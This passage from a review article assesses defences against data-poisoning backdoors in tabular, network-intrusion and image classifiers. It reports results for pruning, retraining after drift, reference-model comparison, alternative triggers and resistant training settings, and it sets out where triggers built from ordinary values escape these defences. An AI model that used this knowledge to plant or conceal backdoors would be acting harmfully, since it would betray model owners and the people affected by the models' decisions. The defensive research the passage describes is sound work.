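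For the FT-Transformer on the forest data, the attack's success rate after pruning was 4 per cent with the single-feature trigger and 99 per cent with CatBack. CatBack's optimised trigger may be harder to remove, but the two groups also pruned and retrained differently. The repair in the CatBack test also left the model less accurate on clean data, at 79 per cent compared with 92 per cent in the other test. Running the same procedure on both triggers would show how much the trigger matters.

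### Retraining after the data change

Real data drift over time, and owners retrain their models to keep up. Retraining could make an attacker's knowledge of the training distribution out of date.

Tajalli and colleagues simulated drift by changing a random quarter of the columns. They replaced every category in those columns with the column's rarest one, and shifted and scaled the numerical values. For example, they might add a fifth of a column's standard deviation to each value, then increase the result by 20 per cent. They applied these changes to the whole test set and a quarter of the training rows, then retrained the model from scratch.

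| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | TabNet | 85 | 19 |
| Adult Census Income | SAINT | 84 | 99 |
| Forest Cover Type | TabNet | 92 | 24 |
| Forest Cover Type | SAINT | 92 | 92 |

The trigger stopped working on TabNet, where both success rates were below the target class's share of the data, but it still worked almost every time on SAINT. Drift without retraining did little to stop the attack. When Tajalli and colleagues changed a random quarter of the values in each test row and kept the old model, the trigger succeeded 91 to 99 per cent of the time on both networks.

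The SAINT results are evidence against relying on scheduled retraining, which has been suggested as a way to remove backdoors over time. The experiment does not explain why the networks differ. The model may also learn the backdoor again if the retraining table still contains the poisoned rows, and an attacker who continues to supply data can adapt the trigger to the new distribution.

### Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

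A model's reaction to one column may look suspicious even if nobody has tampered with the model. In the loan example, changing the housing column alone changes the prediction. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* by comparing the suspect model with a reference model.

One study used a neural network that classifies network connections as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack, with a dataset of over 80 features. The owner trains a reference model to imitate the expected behaviour on a small set of trusted data. For each feature, a search finds the smallest change that makes a model classify most attack traffic (for instance, at least 80 per cent) as harmless. The search tries adding a constant, overwriting the value, and drawing values from harmless traffic.

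The search runs on both models. Let a be the difference between the models in the size of the smallest change, and b the difference in the highest success rate, each divided by the largest such difference for any feature. The feature's score is

score = (a + b + √(a² + b²)) / 3

which can be at most 1.14. When the attacker had poisoned the duration of connections, that feature had a = 1 and b = 0.88, which gives a score of 1.07. The next feature scored 0.67.

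Examining the suspect model without a reference model can be misleading. When the trigger used the rate of packets sent back to the computer that opened the connection, that feature ranked only 21st by the smallest change that succeeded on the suspect model alone. It ranked first, with a score of 0.99, when the suspect model was compared with the reference model.

Spelter and colleagues claim that the poisoned feature always stands out clearly, but one of their tables contradicts this. When they poisoned the total time between returning packets, that feature scored 0.89, second to the packet rate, which scored 0.91 even though they had not poisoned it in that test. An owner who investigated only the top-scoring feature would have checked the wrong one.

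The method also tests one feature at a time. In the loan example, setting everyone's age to 22 would not activate the backdoor for any of the ten applicants, and setting everyone's time in the job to 20 years would activate it only for the renters who are already 22. The comparison could therefore miss a trigger made of several common values. Spelter and colleagues planted two-feature triggers, which needed very little poison, but they report rankings only for single-feature triggers.

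If poisoned rows look ordinary, the owner also cannot find a clean subset to trust by inspecting the data, and has to rely on knowing where the rows came from.

To repair the network, Spelter and colleagues deleted the neurons that responded most to the trigger and retrained it on clean data. The attack success rate fell to 3 per cent or less at four of the five poisoning rates they tested. It was still 26 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.005 per cent, the lowest at which the attack had always succeeded. These results come from one dataset and one kind of network.

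### Alternative triggers

Even when a defence stops the original trigger, other patterns may still produce the attacker's answer. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, call these alternative triggers and looked for them in image classifiers. They start from the average difference between the latent representations of triggered and clean images, which gives a direction d. For each new image x, they then search for small pixel changes that maximise

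−(error on the target label) + β × (z · d)

where z is the image's latent representation and β sets how much the direction counts. The search rewards changes that produce the target label and move the representation the same way as the original trigger did.

The table gives attack success rates on poisoned CIFAR-10 models after each of two defences. BAN retrains a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean network. If a model ignored the trigger, the attack success rate would be about 10 per cent.

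| Original trigger | Original, after BAN (%) | Alternative, after BAN (%) | Original, after NAD (%) | Alternative, after NAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 12 | 81 | 9 | 63 |
| Blended image | 9 | 87 | 8 | 79 |
| WaNet warping | 9 | 82 | 10 | 68 |
| Pattern generated for each image | 21 | 74 | 10 | 85 |

An owner who tested only the original trigger would conclude that the repair had almost always worked. Abad and colleagues also retrained models on correctly labelled images containing alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, new alternative triggers still succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time for three of the four attacks.

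It is less certain that these patterns exploit the backdoor, because small, optimised pixel changes can also make ordinary image classifiers give wrong answers. Before any defence was applied, a search that ignored the direction d and aimed only for the target label succeeded 97 to 99 per cent of the time for three of the four attacks. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers do not work on clean models, but they do not report the same search for alternative triggers on clean models, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from a surviving backdoor. They also claim to prove that alternative triggers are inevitable, but support this with an informal argument instead of a theorem.

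Each alternative trigger works for one image and requires access to the model, which a loan applicant would not normally have. A bank would have more reason to worry if a single set of plausible values worked for many applicants on a repaired model. Abad and colleagues tested only images and left universal alternative triggers to future work.

### Making backdoors harder to learn

An owner can also choose training settings that make a model less likely to learn from a few poisoned examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first measure how much poisoning a model can withstand under its current settings. They plant a test backdoor meant to be easier to learn than any realistic one, with a pattern covering about 5 per cent of each input. They then raise the poisoning rate step by step. The "resistance point" is roughly the rate at which the backdoor reaches half its full effect. For one model trained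 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.006 per cent, or three images.

They then search for settings, such as the learning rate, that maximise

α × clean accuracy − (1 − α) × success of the test backdoor

An owner willing to give up 3 points of accuracy to eliminate a backdoor that always works would set α to 100/103, or 0.97. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that the new settings made models three to five times as resistant to several kinds of backdoor, with only a slight loss of accuracy. If three poisoned images were enough before, a fivefold gain raises the number needed to only 15, so the new settings alone would not stop an attacker who can contribute hundreds. They are more useful when combined with a limit on how much data each supplier can contribute.

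The approach does not require the trigger to look unusual. Knowing the distribution might not help the attacker much here, because triggers made of common values generally need more poisoned data than artificial ones. The evaluation covered images and text, but for a table, the test backdoor could be an out-of-bounds value in one column. However, settings that discourage learning from a few examples may also make the model perform worse for small groups of genuine customers.

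### What each defence assumes

Few of these defences have been tested against in-distribution triggers, so the answers in the third column are partly inferred from how each method works.

| Defence | What it assumes | Does knowledge of the distribution break it? | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range checks | The trigger contains a value outside the valid range | Yes | The training data and valid ranges |
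| Isolation Forest, DBSCAN | Poisoned rows lie apart from clean ones | Often; CatBack largely escaped both | The training data |
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned rows have different latent representations | Sometimes; values typical of the target class helped attackers escape | The training data and a trained model |
| Strongest-feature detector | No natural feature has a stronger effect per example | Only if the trigger already favours the target class, is spread over weak signals or often occurs with other labels | The training data and up to 100,000 training runs |
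| Voting among separate models | The attacker controls fewer rows than the vote margin allows | No, but it cannot correct a trigger that misleads clean models | Enough data to train many models |
| Neural Cleanse, brute-force search | The trigger is small; Neural Cleanse also needs more than two classes | Yes, if the attacker uses several columns | The model and some ordinary inputs |
| Fine-pruning | The backdoor uses neurons the model can do without | Unclear; results varied with the network, dataset and trigger | The model and clean data |
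| Retraining after drift | The changed data weaken the trigger's link to the target class | Unclear; it worked on TabNet but not on SAINT | New data and regular retraining |
| Reference-model comparison | A single column can activate the backdoor | Probably, if only a combination of columns activates it | The model and a small trusted dataset |
| Retraining on a known trigger with correct labels | No other pattern activates the backdoor | Not tested; the known alternatives required access to the model | The trigger and correctly labelled examples |
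| Resistant training settings | Real backdoors need more poison than the test backdoor | Probably not, unless the trigger works without poison | Control over training and many trial runs |
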